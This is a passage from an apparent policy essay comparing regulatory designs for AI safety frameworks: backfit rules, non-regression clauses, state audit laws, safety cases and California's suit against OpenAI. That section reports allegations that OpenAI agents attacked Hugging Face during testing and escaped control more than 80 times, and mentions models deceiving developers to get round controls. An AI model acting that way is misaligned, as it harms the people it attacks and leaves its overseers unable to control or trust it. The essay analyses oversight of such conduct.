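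That happened under a similar rule for equipment. Operators may alter a plant without approval if the alteration passes a set of tests, including that it must not raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. The company that ran the San Onofre plant in California used this rule for much of the redesign of its replacement steam generators. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year in service. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to question the company's reasoning.

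### When the regulator has to prove its case

American nuclear law also requires the regulator, the NRC, to justify most *backfits*, which are new requirements for plants that already have a licence. Under the rule the NRC adopted in 1988, it can normally impose a backfit only if an analysis shows that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. This test doesn't apply if the plant is breaking an existing requirement or if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The 1988 rule replaced a version that judges struck down in 1987 because they thought it could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate.

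The rule has a good purpose. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on a reactor that meets current requirements if the regulator could change those requirements whenever it liked. But the rule makes it hard to require protection against very rare accidents.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC's staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 US reactors with similar containment designs. The benefits they could quantify were smaller than the cost, so they also relied on benefits they could not quantify, such as another independent defence. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters and asked for work on a possible rule instead, which they dropped in 2015.

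An invented example shows how sensitive such a decision is. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, the reactor will run for another 25 years, and an accident in which the filter would prevent $10 billion of damage has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year. The expected benefit is about

25 × (1/50,000) × $10 billion = $5 million,

so the filter fails the test. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $25 million and the filter passes. No plausible operating record could distinguish between those two risks for the reactors concerned. The choice of who bears the burden may therefore matter more than the analysis.

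The NRC has required less justification for relaxing a requirement than for adding one. Under the charter of its internal review committee, staff had to show that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings would be substantial, but not that the savings were worth more than the protection given up. This makes a safety margin above the adequate level easier to remove than to add, so the rule does more to limit new requirements than to preserve existing ones.

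Courts require agencies to give good reasons for relaxing a standard. But the cost of compliance is usually such a reason, because agencies can measure it, while the lost protection is uncertain.

A backfit rule for AI would currently protect weak standards, because most frameworks still promise little. A regulator would have to prove a substantial benefit before asking for more, which would be difficult because nobody has reliable probabilities for AI catastrophes. If developers instead had to justify each reduction, some useless tests would stay in place. But a developer with good grounds for a change, such as Anthropic's for dropping its fixed safety margin, could present them to a regulator.

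### Clauses that forbid going backwards

A *non-regression clause* forbids regulators from weakening a standard. One of the most effective covers American household appliances and bars the energy secretary from amending a standard to permit more energy use or less efficiency. In January 2001, the Energy Department issued a rule requiring new central air conditioners to reach an efficiency rating of 13. The next administration lowered the requirement to 12. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the clause prohibited the change, so the requirement stayed at 13.

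This was easy to enforce because the standard was a number, so nobody could dispute which version was weaker. Environmental groups and states could also sue, and the court could restore the old figure. Few safety commitments are as simple, although some come close. If a clause like this had covered Google DeepMind, it would have applied to the removal of the "2x" figure from its research threshold.

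Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which followed the Robens report, contained a weaker clause. Ministers could gradually replace the old safety statutes with new regulations and codes, but these had to be designed to "maintain or improve" the standards they replaced. In 1994, Parliament gave ministers a separate power to repeal old safety provisions without replacing them. The 1974 clause could not prevent this, because a clause in an ordinary statute binds ministers only until the legislature passes another statute.

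Treaties are harder to amend. Under the 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the European Union, neither side may "weaken or reduce" its labour protections, including workplace health and safety, below their level at the end of that year. The rule also covers failing to enforce the law effectively, so it can apply when enforcement declines but the text of the law stays the same. But it applies only to weakening "in a manner affecting trade or investment". Neither side took a case under it to a panel in the agreement's first four years.

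That condition about trade can be very hard to meet. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under a related clause in a Central American trade agreement, which required the parties to enforce their own labour laws. Trade unions first complained in 2008, and the panel did not rule until 2017. It found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its law at several workplaces, but ruled in Guatemala's favour because the United States had not proved a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade.

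Courts have also read such clauses narrowly. An EU directive on fixed-term work says that implementing it is not a valid reason to reduce workers' general level of protection. Germany then made it easier to hire older workers on fixed-term contracts without a specific reason. In *Mangold* (2005), the EU's highest court objected to the German law as age discrimination but found no breach of this clause, because Germany had made the change to encourage the hiring of older people and not to implement the directive. A government that wants to relax a rule can nearly always name a purpose other than implementing a directive.

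SB 53 has a small non-regression clause, but it protects the state's incident-reporting rules, not the companies' frameworks. California may let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. If the federal rule later falls below that level, the state must withdraw the permission. This design is useful because nobody has to show that the weakening caused harm.

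A similar clause for whole frameworks would be much harder to apply. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed a promise to pause and added regular Risk Reports, and there is no common measure for comparing the two. The law could require each commitment to be at least as strong as before, but then a developer could never replace a poor safeguard with a better one of a different kind. A strict clause would also preserve mistakes, such as the fire rating that allowed flammable cladding on Grenfell Tower. Companies would make fewer promises if they knew they could never withdraw them. Non-regression clauses therefore suit legal minimums better than companies' voluntary promises.

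### Auditors who compare the promise with the work

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The law otherwise resembles California's. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Most provisions apply from January 2027, but the framework duty apparently starts with the audits (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

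New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither it nor SB 53 requires independent audits (Cooley, 2026). The RAISE Act effectively requires large developers to register, and it requires them to pay assessments that fund the law's administration. These fees could make oversight less vulnerable to a tight state budget. NASA's safety offices lacked similar protection when the Shuttle programme funded them.

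| | Applies from | Independent audit of compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | No, though the Code calls for outside testing of models in many cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

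The gap between the EU's and California's maximum penalties widens with a company's revenue. The EU's maximum is roughly 15 times California's maximum for a single violation if the company has revenue of $500 million, and about 1,500 times if it has $50 billion.

An audit can catch problems that a duty to publish cannot, such as a test that a developer promised in its framework but never ran. The summary of the Illinois bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An auditor with real access to an AI developer could pick one promised test and trace it back to the raw results, as the Navy's auditors do in shipyards.

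But the audit measures compliance, and a company can comply more easily after weakening its framework. If a company promises monthly tests, runs them every three months and then changes the promise to match, the next audit will find no violation. Illinois's audits would be more useful if each one also listed what had changed in the framework since the last.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worried the Grenfell inquiry when it looked at building inspectors. California's AB 1405, a bill first introduced in 2025, addresses part of this problem with a public registry. AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to the agency. The registry would make it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record, but developers would still pay their auditors. It also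 wouldn't require developers to have audits, and neither does SB 53.

Employees can see more than any auditor. SB 53 protects only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them if they tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

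### Safety cases for AI

A regulator could also require an AI developer to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and accept or reject the case as HSE did for offshore platforms.

Researchers, including some at the UK's AI Security Institute, have sketched what such arguments might look like. The simplest is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The developer would present tests in which skilled people failed to get useful help with, for example, a weapon, and show that those people had tried hard enough. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it, and would need evidence about how often people or the model itself could get round them.

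This design protects a standard in a way that a compliance audit does not, because the regulator keeps the accepted case, and dropping a test that the argument depends on could invalidate the acceptance. A developer could weaken its general framework, but it would still have to prove the same things for each model.

None of the laws above goes that far. SB 53 requires a company to report summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but does not require anyone's approval. The EU's Code comes closer, because signatories must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable, but they can release the model without waiting for the office to agree.

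Like HSE, the regulator would need expert staff, access to the work and time to challenge the developer. Time may be the scarcest of these, judging by how slow Anthropic's laboratory trials were. If the regulator took months over each case, it would delay products whose risks might turn out to be small, but with a short deadline it might approve arguments it had not understood. Developers also change how they use a model inside the company before they release it, so a check at release would come too late for some risks. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in a test.

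### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the most prominent enforcement case so far. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 as part of a wider inquiry and sued the company on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes conduct that SB 53 seems meant to deter. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press for *California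 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Yet the front of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still play a part. But the older laws have advantages for the state. A court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it, while SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its own framework. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

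SB 53's narrower definition of a reportable incident may also matter. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Other parts of the definition cover harm on a catastrophic scale and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An attack that steals data but hurts nobody could fall outside all of these, so OpenAI might have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

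Bonta seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

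If Bonta wins, the case will show that a developer can face consequences for weak safety practices whatever its framework promises, but it will not make frameworks harder to weaken. Such broad laws, like the general duty clause for American employers, can apply to conduct that no specific rule covers, but they are usually enforced after something has gone wrong.

### One rule for every competitor

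Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses in their safety standards that take into account what their rivals do. A binding rule for every developer would remove most of the argument for these clauses.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. In practice, the template applies to nearly all large American developers, since most want customers in all three states. It requires them to write a framework but doesn't set common safeguards. A developer that promises to pause at a threshold and one that promises to hold a meeting would both comply. A careful developer can therefore still complain that its rivals have promised less.

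Applying a safety rule to all competitors can remove the complaint that it puts some at a disadvantage, but it also gives them a shared interest in a lenient rule. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's load line law limited how deeply merchant ships could sit in the water, and British owners complained that foreign ships carried more cargo. In 1906, Parliament applied the limit to foreign ships using British ports. This settled the complaint without a treaty, because foreign owners needed the ports. But the government also revised its tables that year so that many ships could load more deeply.

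On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a non-binding accord on "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the text describes the accord as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles" that would hold the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

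The accord has an advantage over the companies' separate frameworks because several of the fiercest competitors made the same promise on the same day. If one dropped its external auditor, the others could cite the text against it. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it or interpret "robust" loosely without being fined. Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign. A signatory that fears its rivals are cutting corners therefore still has almost as much reason to do the same. The state laws, except the one in Illinois, specify less about auditing than the accord does, but they allow fines for companies that break their commitments.

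A federal statute could give every American developer the same enforceable minimum, but it could also weaken the existing rules. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent the states from regulating AI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Illinois could keep its audits if Congress set a minimum and let states require more. But a single national rule that left out audits and barred states from adding them could end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.
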